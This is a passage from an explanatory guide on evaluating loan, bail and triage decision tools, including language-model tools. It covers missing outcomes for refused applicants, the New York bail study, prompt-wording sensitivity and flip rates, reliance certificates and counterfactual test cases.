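The table does show what the office needs to find out. Using the tool would replace 100 borrowers, 28 of whom didn't repay, with 100 people the officers refused. The tool does better if fewer than 28 of those people would have failed to repay. That is much easier to argue about than the tool's overall accuracy. An unpaid rate of 28% would be high for this office, which counts in the tool's favour, but the officers had a reason for refusing these people and may have been right.

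### Limiting how different the refused cases can be

The worst case in that calculation, in which all 100 default, is hard to believe. Rambachan and colleagues offer a way to rule out such extremes without assuming that refused and approved applicants are the same. The evaluator sets a limit on how much more likely refused applicants are to default than approved applicants with similar files, then calculates the best and worst results within that limit. Statisticians call this approach partial identification because the answer is a range rather than a single number.

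Suppose approved applicants with files similar to those of the disputed 100 had an unpaid rate of 10%. The office assumes that the refused applicants' rate would have been at least 10%, but no more than a chosen multiple of it.

| Refused applicants are at most | Unpaid among the 100 | Tool's unpaid rate |
|---|---|---|
| As risky as similar approved applicants | 10 | 7.4% |
| Twice as risky | 10 to 20 | 7.4% to 8.9% |
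| Three times as risky | 10 to 30 | 7.4% to 10.3% |

The tool beats the officers as long as the refused applicants are less than 2.8 times as risky as the approved ones they resemble. Rambachan and colleagues call such a threshold the "breakdown" level. The office can't tell from its files whether the true ratio is above or below 2.8, but it can ask its officers what they knew when they refused these applicants and how often that kind of information turned out to matter.

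The researchers tried their method on 372,346 personal-loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. If unfunded applicants could be up to twice as likely to default as similar funded ones, the average squared error of a conventional risk score could range from slightly below its value on funded loans to 27% above it. If the bank funded only the third of applications rated safest, switching from the conventional score to one that allowed for hidden differences between funded and unfunded applicants would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

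Comparisons between groups are just as sensitive. On the funded loans, the conventional score looked more accurate for people with higher incomes. Rambachan and colleagues calculate how large a hidden difference would have to be to make that gap disappear across all applicants, so a bank can judge whether a difference of that size is plausible before reporting the gap as fact.

Other data can help set the limit. A lender may be able to see whether a refused applicant later defaulted on a credit card. If card defaults are as informative about refused applicants as about approved ones, they narrow the range. The assumption could fail if, for instance, refused applicants fell behind on their cards because they couldn't get the loan.

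An evaluator can sometimes show that a tool is worse than an alternative, whatever the refused applicants would have done. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study tools that make decisions about two groups of people. They measure accuracy by each group's error rate and fairness by the gap between the groups' approval rates. A tool is on the frontier if no other rule using the same information is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one.

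A simplified example shows how this can work with missing outcomes. Suppose the aim is to approve the people who would repay. Officers approved 90% of one type of applicant, and 95% of those borrowers repaid, so at least 85.5% of that type would have repaid, even if everyone refused would have defaulted. Officers also approved 80% of another type, and 70% of those borrowers defaulted, so at least 56% of that type would have defaulted. A tool that refuses the first type and approves the second makes avoidable mistakes. Whatever the missing outcomes are, approving applicants of the first type in place of an equal number of the second within each group would reduce errors in both groups and leave their approval rates unchanged.

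Liu and colleagues generalise this to all possible rules. They give a test for whether a yes-or-no tool could be on the frontier under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it couldn't, their method constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could be useful in US employment discrimination cases, where one legal question is whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. Failing the test proves that a tool is inferior to some alternative, but a tool that passes might be on the frontier only under an unlikely set of missing outcomes. Their October 2026 draft contains the theory, and they are still working on software and applications to real data.

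The loan office can't settle its question this way because officers refused all 100 disputed applicants. It needs either an assumption about them or more information.

### Comparing strict and lenient officers

A more lenient colleague's files may contain some of the missing information. Suppose an office assigns loan applications to its officers at random. A strict officer gets 1,000 applications and approves 700, and 70 of those loans go unpaid. A lenient officer gets another 1,000 and approves 900, and 108 of those loans go unpaid. The lenient officer's files therefore show whether many applicants whom the strict officer would have refused repaid their loans.

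A method called contraction, which Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes advantage of this:

1. Take the 900 applications that the lenient officer approved, all of which have known outcomes.
2. Have the tool rank them by risk and refuse the riskiest until 700 remain.
3. Count the unpaid loans among those 700 and compare them with the strict officer's 70.

Suppose 49 of the tool's 700 approved loans go unpaid. Both sides started with 1,000 random files and approved 700, so the comparison is fair, and nobody had to guess an outcome. The gap of 21 unpaid loans is about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

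However, contraction tests the tool together with the lenient officer, who had already refused 100 applicants, perhaps because of something the file didn't mention. Suppose the tool alone would have refused 80 of those 100 and approved the other 20. To reach 700 approvals, it would keep 680 of the lenient officer's. If 46 of those 680 loans went unpaid, the tool's total would be between 46 and 66, or 6.6% to 9.4%. That range is much narrower than 6.0% to 20.3%, and all of it is below the strict officer's 10%. But in the worst case the tool would have only four fewer unpaid loans than the strict officer, a difference well within chance, so the office would want more files before relying on it.

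The method also needs a lenient officer with many cases, and it can't test the tool at a higher approval rate than that officer's. The tool has to rank applicants by risk so that the office can make it stricter by degrees. If a language model answers only "approve" or "refuse", the office would need to get a risk score from it and check that the resulting order makes sense.

Random assignment is essential. If the office sends its hardest files to its most experienced officer, that officer will seem strict whatever their standards are. Few organisations assign files by lottery, but a rota can have nearly the same effect, and researchers then call the assignment quasi-random. Rambachan and colleagues mention courts that assign judges to defendants at random, and hospitals where the shift or day of the week on which a patient arrives affects the doctors' decisions. An evaluator can check whether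 different officers' files look similar only on recorded facts, such as income and household size. Officers also mustn't affect repayment except through their lending decisions. If the lenient officer also phones borrowers before each payment is due, the calls partly explain the low number of unpaid loans.

Randomly assigning applicants to officers can also narrow the bounds without a tool that ranks people. Based on the lenient officer's records, between 108 and 208 of every 1,000 borrowers wouldn't repay if the office lent to everyone, depending on how many of the 100 refused applicants would have repaid. The range from the strict officer's records alone is 70 to 370, because any number of the 300 refused applicants might have failed to repay. Since both officers received the same mix of applicants, apart from chance differences, the narrower range applies to both. The strict officer's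 300 refusals must therefore include between 38 and 138 people who wouldn't have repaid, or 13% to 46%.

Even so, the 100 people whom only the tool would approve could be the best or the worst of those 300. To learn about those 100, the office has to repeat the calculation separately for each type of file, and each result is less certain because it rests on fewer cases.

Some economists go further and extrapolate to an imaginary officer who approves everyone. In the example, raising the approval rate from 70% to 90% adds 38 unpaid loans per 1,000 applicants. If the trend continued in a straight line, raising it to 100% would add another 19, for a total of 127. This gives a single number instead of a range, but the straight line is a strong assumption. Even a lenient officer refused the last 100 applicants, so they may be much riskier than the trend suggests.

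### The New York bail study

The best-known application of these ideas is a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. Judges there decided whether to release defendants before trial. The researchers trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, and asked whether following its predictions would have led to better decisions than the judges made.

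The labels were missing only for people whom judges detained. The record shows whether people whom judges released came back to court, including those the model would detain. Nobody knows whether the detained people whom the model would release would have come back.

Some of the evidence needed only the known outcomes. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those they released failed to appear. The researchers also used contraction, since the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. They started with the defendants released by the most lenient judges and let the model choose which of them to detain. Its choices would have prevented more missed court dates than stricter judges prevented by detaining the same number of additional people. Stricter judges detained people from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the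 next-riskiest defendants.

The study's headline figures come from a simulation covering every defendant, in which the model could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduce the number detained by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. These figures are less secure than the contraction results because the researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved from the behaviour of similar defendants whom judges released. They then varied the assumption that the two groups would behave alike to see how much it affected the results, an informal version of the limits that Rambachan and colleagues later worked out in full.

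The main objection to the study is that judges may have been considering more than risk. Mitchell and colleagues note that a judge may also consider the defendant's well-being or whether the defendant has someone to care for. A judge who releases a risky defendant with small children hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk. Researchers call this problem omitted payoff bias, because the comparison leaves out some of the decision-maker's aims and so makes the decision-maker look worse than they are.

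New York law somewhat weakens this objection. Failure to appear was the only legal basis for these decisions in the city's non-felony cases, according to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance. The researchers also checked other outcomes, including violent crime, and found that the model could improve on those and reduce racial disparities in detention. If judges had been accepting more missed court dates in exchange for less crime, a model that ignored crime should have done worse on crime than the judges did.

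Ashesh Rambachan later tested more directly whether different aims could explain the judges' choices, using 758,027 New York pretrial decisions. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he found that the decisions of at least 32% of the judges were inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, meaning that they didn't consistently choose the option with the best expected balance of harms and benefits. Weighing the risks differently from the model therefore doesn't fully explain those judges' decisions. But a test like this has to specify which aims a judge might reasonably have, so it can't rule out every other explanation. It also doesn't show that the remaining judges decided well.

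According to the digest, the researchers also simplified each decision to a choice between release and detention, without modeling the amount of bail. In practice, many judges set an amount, and the defendant goes free only after paying it. Whether there is an outcome to observe can therefore depend on the defendant's savings as well as the judge's opinion. The study compares the model's decisions with the judges', and researchers need trials with real judges to learn what happens when a judge sees the predictions and can ignore them.

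### Approving a few refused cases on purpose

The most direct solution is to approve a random sample of the people the organisation would normally refuse and see what happens. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from a lender that had done this with small consumer loans. Because the lender had approved these loans at random, they represented everyone who applied, and the researchers could use them to check methods that others had tested only on accepted customers. They found that testing a model on accepted customers alone makes it look better than it will be in use.

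They also tested reject inference, the common practice of guessing how refused applicants would have repaid and adding those guesses to the training data. Even their improved version produced only modest gains, and correcting the evaluation helped more. Their method starts with an estimate of each refused applicant's chance of default, uses it to draw a random outcome for each one, and scores the model on accepted and refused applicants together. It then repeats the draw and scoring many times and averages the scores. Using these scores to decide how many applicants to accept increased profit by about 8% in their experiments. However, the method depends on the starting estimates, and a lender with no random approvals has no reliable way to check them.

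A small experiment could be enough for the loan office. Suppose it receives more applications like the disputed 100, approves 50 of them at random, and seven go unpaid. That is 14%, and allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 7% and 26%, which is below the 28% at which the tool would be no better than the officers. The office would then have good evidence that the tool's choices would leave fewer loans unpaid, at the cost of seven small loans.

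The office can try this only with applicants it may lawfully approve. It can't waive the income limit for an experiment, but it can choose at random among close calls, or among eligible people it would otherwise turn away because the fund is short. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing people it considers dangerous just to learn whether they are. In such cases, the outcomes for the people who seem most dangerous will stay unknown, and evaluators should limit their conclusions to everyone else.

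IBM Research (2021) treats the choice of how many cases to approve in this way as a balance between losses now and better decisions later. A refusal counts as 0, a successful approval as 1 − *c* and a failed one as −*c*, where *c* is the cost of approving someone. Approving a person with success probability *p* is therefore worth *p* − *c* on average, so an organisation that knew every *p* would approve only people whose *p* was above *c*. An organisation that is still learning should sometimes approve people whose estimated *p* is slightly below *c*, because the result will improve later decisions about similar applicants. If it updates its model using only the people it accepts, it may never discover that it was wrong about a group it always refuses.

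### When the outcome itself is the wrong target

Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead if the outcome isn't what the organisation cares about. The standard example is a health-care algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described in 2019. US health systems used it to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score, and fewer of them qualified for extra help than their health warranted.

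None of the methods above would have caught this, because no outcomes were missing. The health systems knew what every patient's care had cost, and the algorithm predicted those costs well for both groups. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with a different outcome, patients' health, including how many chronic conditions they had.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides a framework for spotting such problems, with five reasons why a recorded outcome can differ from the one decision-makers have in mind. Three concern gaps in the record: selective labels, selection bias (when past decisions leave some groups with few known outcomes) and confounding (when something unrecorded, like the worrying phone call, affected both the decision and the outcome). The other two, measurement error and intervention effects, can be a problem even when the record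 has no gaps.

The health-cost case went wrong because of measurement error, which also makes re-arrests an imperfect measure of actual crime. Measurement error can also affect lending. Mitchell and colleagues point out that many immigrant communities have historically borrowed and lent informally. Loans repaid within the community never reach a credit file, so a model trained on bank records may underestimate how reliable these borrowers are.

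Intervention effects occur when the decision changes the outcome, as it did for the hospital patients who avoided complications because staff gave them priority. Suppose loan officers phone the borrowers they are most worried about and help them reschedule payments. A tool may then learn to approve similar people, whose loans will go unpaid more often if nobody phones them.

An evaluator therefore needs to know which hypothetical outcome the tool should predict. For lending and bail decisions, it is what will happen if the person gets the loan or is released. For tutoring, it is what will happen if the student doesn't get help.

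Guerdan and colleagues separate two steps that developers tend to merge: choosing a recorded outcome to stand for the real goal, and predicting that outcome. The usual accuracy tests check only the prediction, so a high score on test data doesn't show that the outcome was a good choice. To check the choice, they recommend training the model on one imperfect outcome and testing whether its predictions also fit others that experts consider relevant. The loan office could check whether applicants with high risk scores also miss their first payment, ask for more time, or fall behind on rent. If the scores match only one of these, the tool may be predicting a quirk of the office's bookkeeping.

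This check has limits, because all the available outcomes may share the same flaw. For example, a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have low costs and few diagnoses. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that observed data alone can't reveal whether a difference between two groups is real or comes from biased labels. Experts have to look at how the data came about and sometimes run a separate study. Good records make that easier. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks dataset creators to describe who chose the labels and how, and to flag labels with a high risk of bias, such as substitutes for what they really wanted to measure.

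Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which evaluators suppose the tool could perfectly predict the recorded outcome, then ask what would still be wrong. It differs from Coston and colleagues' oracle question, which starts with what staff would like to know. If the loan office's tool could predict every unpaid loan, it would refuse the man who met all the rules and then lost his job. It would also favour applicants with savings, who are likely to repay but need an emergency loan least. The office should therefore use repayment to estimate what the tool would cost its fund, and rely on its blind reviewers to judge whether the tool's decisions are correct.

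## Testing whether the wording of the prompt changes the recommendation

The blind reviews and repayment records both test the loan office's tool with only one prompt. A staff member wrote that prompt, and a colleague would have worded it differently. If the colleague's wording would have changed an applicant's result, that result depends on a drafting choice rather than on the rules or the facts. Researchers call this weakness prompt sensitivity, and it can't be detected from an agreement rate.

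### Two prompts with the same score

Suppose two prompts each match the recorded decision on 900 of the office's 1,000 files, so both score 90%. If the only answers are "approve" and "refuse", their recommendations differ wherever one matches the record and the other doesn't. With the same 90% scores, the prompts could give identical recommendations on every file, if both miss the same 100, or different recommendations on 200 files (20%), if they miss entirely different ones.

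The problem is older than language models. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) analyzed data on COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending, and found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of the people in the data.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) also found that changing only the prompt can change many of a model's answers while barely affecting its accuracy. On a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35% right regardless of the order of the answer options, with less than half a percentage point of variation. But on about 60% of the questions, at least one reordering changed its answer. That 60% is high partly because the model is old and weak, and partly because a question counts if its answer changes under any of the orderings.

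An average can stay steady while individual verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge which of two AI systems had better answered each of 500 questions. Running the same prompt again moved the overall score by about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual verdicts. Between the first two runs, 56 verdicts moved towards one system and 49 towards the other. These changes hardly matter when ranking two systems, but they matter to a loan applicant, who gets a single verdict.

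### Picking the prompt with the best agreement

An office whose first prompt matches the record 90% of the time will probably edit the wording, rerun the old files and keep the version that agrees most with the record. That version's score will then overstate its long-run agreement. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that equally good prompts get different scores on a limited set of files, so choosing the highest score favours the luckiest prompt. If an office tries 20 prompts on 100 files, and each would match the record 90% of the time in the long run, the best one will score about 95% on average, assuming the prompts miss files independently of each other. Real prompts tend to miss many of the same files, which makes the inflation smaller.

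*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compared 36 prompts with an original one. On a dataset of online comments, the best prompt improved accuracy for the worst-served group by 1.9 percentage points, but the best of 36 would have gained 2.7 points by chance alone. On another dataset, the best gain was 2.7 times what chance would give, so trying many prompts can find a real improvement.

The office has to hold back some files while editing the prompt and test the edited prompt on them, because a higher score on the files used for editing may be luck. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the cases used for editing and 5.2 points on new ones, so about a third of the apparent gain didn't carry over. Scores from small samples are even less reliable. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that each got 16 of 24 development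 cases right but differed by more than eight points on 120 held-back cases. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a gain of five to seven points on 20 medical consultations disappeared on 47 others.

That paper recommends scoring the existing prompt on the held-back cases before the search starts, then running only the final candidate on them, once. The office should adopt the new prompt only if it scores higher than the existing one on those cases. If staff look at the held-back score, edit the prompt and try again, they are using the held-back cases to edit the prompt too.

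Testing on held-back files guards against choosing a prompt that scored well by luck, but not against errors in the recorded decisions. If officers often mistake two-weekly payslips for weekly ones, an instruction to treat every undated payslip as weekly will raise agreement on the held-back files too. The office should therefore score the final prompt against blind decisions.

### Running the test

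The office can test the wording without knowing the correct answers, so it can use any case files, even undecided ones. The test measures the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the recommendation changes between two versions of the input or between two runs.

1. Draw a random sample of files, then add extra close calls, such as files on which two blind reviewers disagreed.
2. Write several versions of the prompt that mean the same thing. The office could paraphrase the instructions, put the expense before the income, ask "refuse or approve?" instead of "approve or refuse?", or present the file as a table. It could also swap a gain for a loss, so that "paid nine of her last ten bills on time" becomes "paid one of her last ten bills late".
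3. Have people who know the rules confirm that the meaning is unchanged, before anyone sees the results.
4. Run every version at least twice.
5. Calculate the flip rate between runs of the same wording and between runs of different wordings.
6. Report both rates for each type of case.
7. Repeat the test after any change to the model or the prompt.

People have to do the third step because software is unreliable at it. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, note that common similarity scores can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as close in meaning. They checked rewrites with a program that tests whether each version implies the other, then with a language model, and finally with a clinician. Language models alone may not be enough. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, used two to look for changed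 facts in rewritten consumer complaints. One flagged 3.3% of the rewrites as materially different and the other 11.7%, and the two seldom flagged the same ones (kappa 0.16).

Repeats are still needed when the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, is set to zero. Yorke's verdicts changed on 21.2% of questions at that setting. Repeats also can't replace rewording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three chatbots selected genes from experimental data, and each gave the same selection on every rerun. After a small change to the wording, Claude's selections still overlapped completely, but Gemini's overlap fell to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

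The last step matters because one prompt's stability does not reliably predict another's. The flip rate between identical runs ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% across Yorke's eight versions of the instructions. A supplier may also update a model without changing its name, so the office should ask for a fixed version and record which one it tested.

### A worked example

The loan office tests two wordings, A and B, on 200 easy files and 100 close calls, and runs each wording twice. Close calls make up a third of this sample but only a tenth of the caseload, so the bottom row gives them a tenth of the weight.

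| | Flips between runs of the same wording | Flips between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Easy files (200) | 4 (2%) | 16 (8%) |
| Close calls (100) | 12 (12%) | 38 (38%) |
| Whole caseload | 3% | 11% |

Out of 1,000 applicants, about 30 would get a different recommendation if the office ran the same prompt again, and about 110 would if it ran the other wording. Given the number of files tested, the 11% is uncertain by three or four percentage points either way.

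To separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation, Yorke subtracts the average flip rate within the two wordings from the flip rate between them. Here that leaves 11% − 3% = 8 percentage points. The reason for subtracting the average is clearest on a single file. Suppose the tool approves it with probability *a* under wording A and *b* under wording B. Then

flips between two runs of A = 2a(1 − a)

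flips between two runs of B = 2b(1 − b)

flips between a run of A and a run of B = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

Subtracting the average of the first two lines from the third leaves (a − b)². This is zero only if the wording doesn't affect the applicant's chances, so a value clearly above zero is evidence that it does.

Some flips are expected on close calls, but easy files account for 72 of the 110 flips per 1,000 applicants. An easy file has one correct answer, so whenever the two wordings disagree, one of them is wrong. They disagree on 8% of easy files, so their average error rate on those files is at least 4%. The office learned this without asking a reviewer to decide anything.

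The 16 easy files that flipped are also the best place to look for a cause. If most of them include overtime pay, for example, the prompt is probably unclear about whether overtime counts as income.

### What recent tests have found

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of gain and loss framing. They wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health care, finance, careers and consumer rights, such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment. Each scenario came with four probabilities of success and three ways of stating them, which made 2,880 prompts. A gain version might give a 60% chance of a good outcome, and the matching loss version would give a 40% chance of not getting it. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

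Switching between the gain and loss versions changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Only 0.63% of cases went from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. In the most common change, the model gave an uncertain answer when the prompt mentioned success and "no" when it mentioned failure.

Framing can matter even when it rarely reverses a recommendation. If the loan office's tool could answer "uncertain" and the office sent those files to a senior officer, the framing would affect which applicants got a second look. An evaluator who counted only complete reversals would miss this effect.

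To rule out ordinary variation, Zhang and colleagues ran 32 of the scenarios three times each on three models. Repeats of the same version disagreed 7.1% of the time, while gain and loss versions disagreed 34.3% of the time. Telling the models to look past the framing reduced disagreement between gain and loss versions from 34.2% to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in every prompt reduced it to 6.7%, about the same as between repeats. An office can often do this easily by having its software present figures the same way in every file. Zhang and colleagues caution that this makes advice more consistent but not necessarily better. Most of their scenarios have no agreed correct answer, so the study can't show which version produced better advice.

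In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models judge the urgency of 78 patient descriptions, comparing their answers with labels that physicians had agreed on. They ran four small models with an ordinary prompt, then with a stricter one that limited the explanation to two or three sentences.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, stricter prompt | Change in points |
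|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.5% | 75.6% | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1% | 70.5% | −2.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.0% | 74.4% | +15.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.0% | 29.5% | −20.5 |

Qwen is clearly better than Mistral with the ordinary prompt, but Mistral is slightly ahead with the stricter one, so a clinic's choice of model could depend on which prompt it used. The net changes for Mistral and DeepSeek are 12 and 16 patients, respectively. More recommendations than that may have changed, because gains in some cases can offset losses in others.

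The stricter prompt changed more than the wording, though. DeepSeek-R1 works through a problem at length before answering, and Marimuthu and colleagues think the limit cut that reasoning short. The result is therefore better evidence for an effect of format instructions on accuracy than for an effect of harmless rewording. An office that shortens its tool's explanations to save officers' time should test the tool again.

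Some tests find much less sensitivity. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026), models judged whether a moderator should step into an online discussion, and their answers stayed broadly consistent across five versions of the instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found more sensitivity in a very small test. It ran two equivalent prompts 20 times each on ten questions with two models, and the majority verdict changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 question-model pairs. Because results vary this much, an office has to measure its own tool on its own files.

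### When the applicant's wording matters

The prompt includes the case file, so some of its wording comes from the applicant. Two people with the same income and a broken boiler may describe their situation very differently, and the office can't fix that by writing better instructions.

Priest tested whether wording changes AI decisions, using 1,000 complaints about US financial firms. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, which varied the writer's apparent age, education, social status and location while trying to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money, another remedy or nothing. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. For 22.9% of the complaints, GPT-5-mini awarded money in some styles but not in others.

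Comparing groups would have missed most of these changes. Complaints written in styles associated with older, more educated or higher-status writers led to money slightly more often, but the gaps were at most half a percentage point. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. When Priest reran GPT-4o-mini on identical texts, 2.8% of its decisions changed, counting all three possible remedies. Rewrites that accidentally altered a fact explain few of the changes. In a check on 40 complaints, leaving out the suspect rewrites hardly reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate of conflicting decisions.

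Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's gaps between education levels and between status levels by roughly 90%. But it reversed two of the gaps in another system, and it did not detectably make individual decisions more stable. Taking a majority vote across three standard styles lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of conflicting decisions only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

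If neither a standard style nor a vote solves the problem, the office can run each new file with two or three wordings of the prompt. If the recommendations differ, it can give the file to an officer without a recommendation.

### A certificate for a single recommendation

A flip rate describes the tool across many files, but an officer considering one recommendation may want to know how well supported that one is. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate" for this purpose, meant for choices between two options where nobody can look up the right answer. The paper defines "warrant" as the range of situations in which a recommendation is supported, and estimates it with four tiers of tests.

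Suppose the loan office asks its model whether a bank statement or a tax return is better proof of a market trader's income, and the model recommends the tax return.

| Tier | Test | Example | Category if the answer first changes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Ask the same question again | Ten repeats | No Warrant |
| T1 | Reword it without changing the decision | Swap the options, or ask which is worse | No Warrant |
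| T2 | Make the situation more specific | A trader who started this year | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | Make it broader, or move to a related one | Any self-employed applicant | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that passes all four tiers gets Strong Warrant. Passing a later tier can't make up for failing an earlier one, so an answer that changes when someone swaps the options gets No Warrant, however well it does elsewhere.

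The categories can guide the officer's next step. A new trader may not have filed a tax return yet, so the model might switch to the bank statement at T2. The original advice would then have Conditional Warrant, and the officer would need to ask when the trader started. If the answer changes only at T3, the advice appears sound for market traders based on this test, but the office shouldn't make it a rule for all self-employed people.

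Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc checked whether the certificate behaves as a measure of it should. They used 100 everyday and professional questions, seven models, and a language model that wrote the variations automatically. The checks covered four things:

- Whether the variations did what they were supposed to. Most of a group of 18 people put 23 of 24 sampled variations in the intended tier.
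- Whether the certificate could rank questions with known answers. Subject experts wrote or checked 40 more questions, ten for each category. The average category rose in the expected order, or at least never fell, for all six models tested, and the trend was statistically significant for five. The exact category matched the experts' only 30% to 60% of the time.
- Whether people agreed more on questions with stronger warrant. About 20 people answered each of the 100 questions, and the correlation was positive for all seven models and significant for six, where it ranged from 0.37 to 0.59.
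- Whether asking the model how confident it was would do just as well. Two models said they were 100% confident in an answer that then failed both T0 and T1, and for five of the seven models the certificate predicted human agreement significantly better than confidence alone.

This is reasonable evidence that the certificate measures something real, though human agreement is a weak test of whether advice is good. It is much weaker evidence that an officer can trust the category on any one recommendation, because the category often differed from the experts' own. The T3 results added no significant information about human agreement for any model, perhaps because few recommendations reached T3.

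The pass rule is strict because a single changed answer fails a tier. The first two tiers together involve about 14 questions on average. If a model randomly changed its answers to 2% of them, about a quarter of its recommendations would get No Warrant for that reason alone (1 − 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.25). The certificate records the number of changed answers at each tier, and an officer should check that number before dismissing a recommendation.

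The opposite mistake is also possible, because the tests cover only some of the relevant situations. Vardi and Sedoc also point out that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything it recommends. They advise trying a model on varied questions first to check for this, and they don't intend people to decide whether to act based on the certificate alone.

### A tool can be stable and wrong

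The main objection to all these tests is that a model can be consistent and still be wrong, as a stubborn model can. A program that refuses every loan has a flip rate of zero. The St George's admissions program, with its fixed penalties, would also have passed.

A model can give the same wrong answer consistently, and Ganesh and colleagues show that this matters in practice. They asked which antibiotic to give a pregnant woman who might have Lyme disease. One version of Llama 3 changed its answer depending on the order of the options. Another chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, every time. On a set of questions about popular misconceptions, most of the models' errors were similarly persistent. They also found that four common methods for detecting false answers were better at identifying unstable answers than wrong ones.

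Agreement between two different models can be more reliable for some answers than for others. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, found that two models were usually right when they agreed that a patient could manage at home, but unreliable when they agreed that a case needed urgent review.

Trying to lower the flip rate can make a tool worse. If the loan office tells its tool to refuse whenever there is any doubt, the close calls will stop flipping because the tool refuses them all. Whenever the office makes the tool more stable, it should check that accuracy and the approval rate have not fallen.

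Flip rates can still prove that a tool is unreliable. If every file has one correct answer and two wordings disagree on 11% of files, their average accuracy can't be above 94.5%. A flip rate of zero doesn't limit accuracy, since the tool could be right or wrong on every file. It does show that, for the wordings tested, the applicant's result didn't depend on which one the office used.

The office can work out what to fix by combining the two kinds of test. It can run several wordings on the files its blind reviewers have already decided and sort the results into three groups, as Ganesh and colleagues do with their questions. Files the tool gets right under nearly every wording need no further work. Files it gets wrong under nearly every wording suggest that the prompt misstates a rule or the model misapplies one, and rerunning them won't help. For the remaining files, the result depends on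 the wording. Ganesh and colleagues count all of these as unreliable, including the ones the tool got right with the office's actual prompt.

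## Testing with cases altered in one respect

An evaluator can copy a case file, change one fact, and check whether the tool's recommendation changes. The altered copy is called a counterfactual case. The recommendation should stay the same if the changed fact is irrelevant under the rules, like the applicant's name, but it should change if the fact is decisive, like an income that now exceeds the limit.

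A tool has to pass both tests. A program that refuses every loan would pass the first and fail the second.

Both tests come from software engineering. Even when programmers can't say what a program's output should be, they can often say how two outputs should relate. Checking that relation is called metamorphic testing. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied it to language software in *Beyond Accuracy*, with a method called CheckList. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains that the method compares the outputs for a text and an altered copy, instead of marking either output as correct.

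Ribeiro and colleagues used this method to test commercial programs that rate texts as positive or negative. Changing a place name in a tweet addressed to an airline shouldn't affect the rating, but it changed Google's rating in 20.8% of cases. Adding a phrase like "You are lame" should never make a rating more positive, but it did in 34.6% of cases. Neither test requires knowing the correct rating for the original text, so the loan office could run similar tests on undecided files.

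Also in 2020, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts make small edits to test questions, usually in ways that changed the right answer (*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*). An original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Models did up to 25% worse on the edited versions, because the original tests had gaps that let models succeed with simple shortcuts.

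### Building the pairs

The office's written rules show which facts ought to matter. Suppose the income limit is $2,000 a month, and an applicant meets every condition.

| Rule | Change that should turn approval into refusal | Change that should make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the district | Address moves just outside the boundary | Address moves to another street inside it |
| Income below $2,000 | $1,950 becomes $2,050 | $1,950 becomes $1,900 |
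| Urgent expense in the past 30 days | Repair bill is 33 days old instead of 28 | Repair bill is 26 days old instead of 28 |
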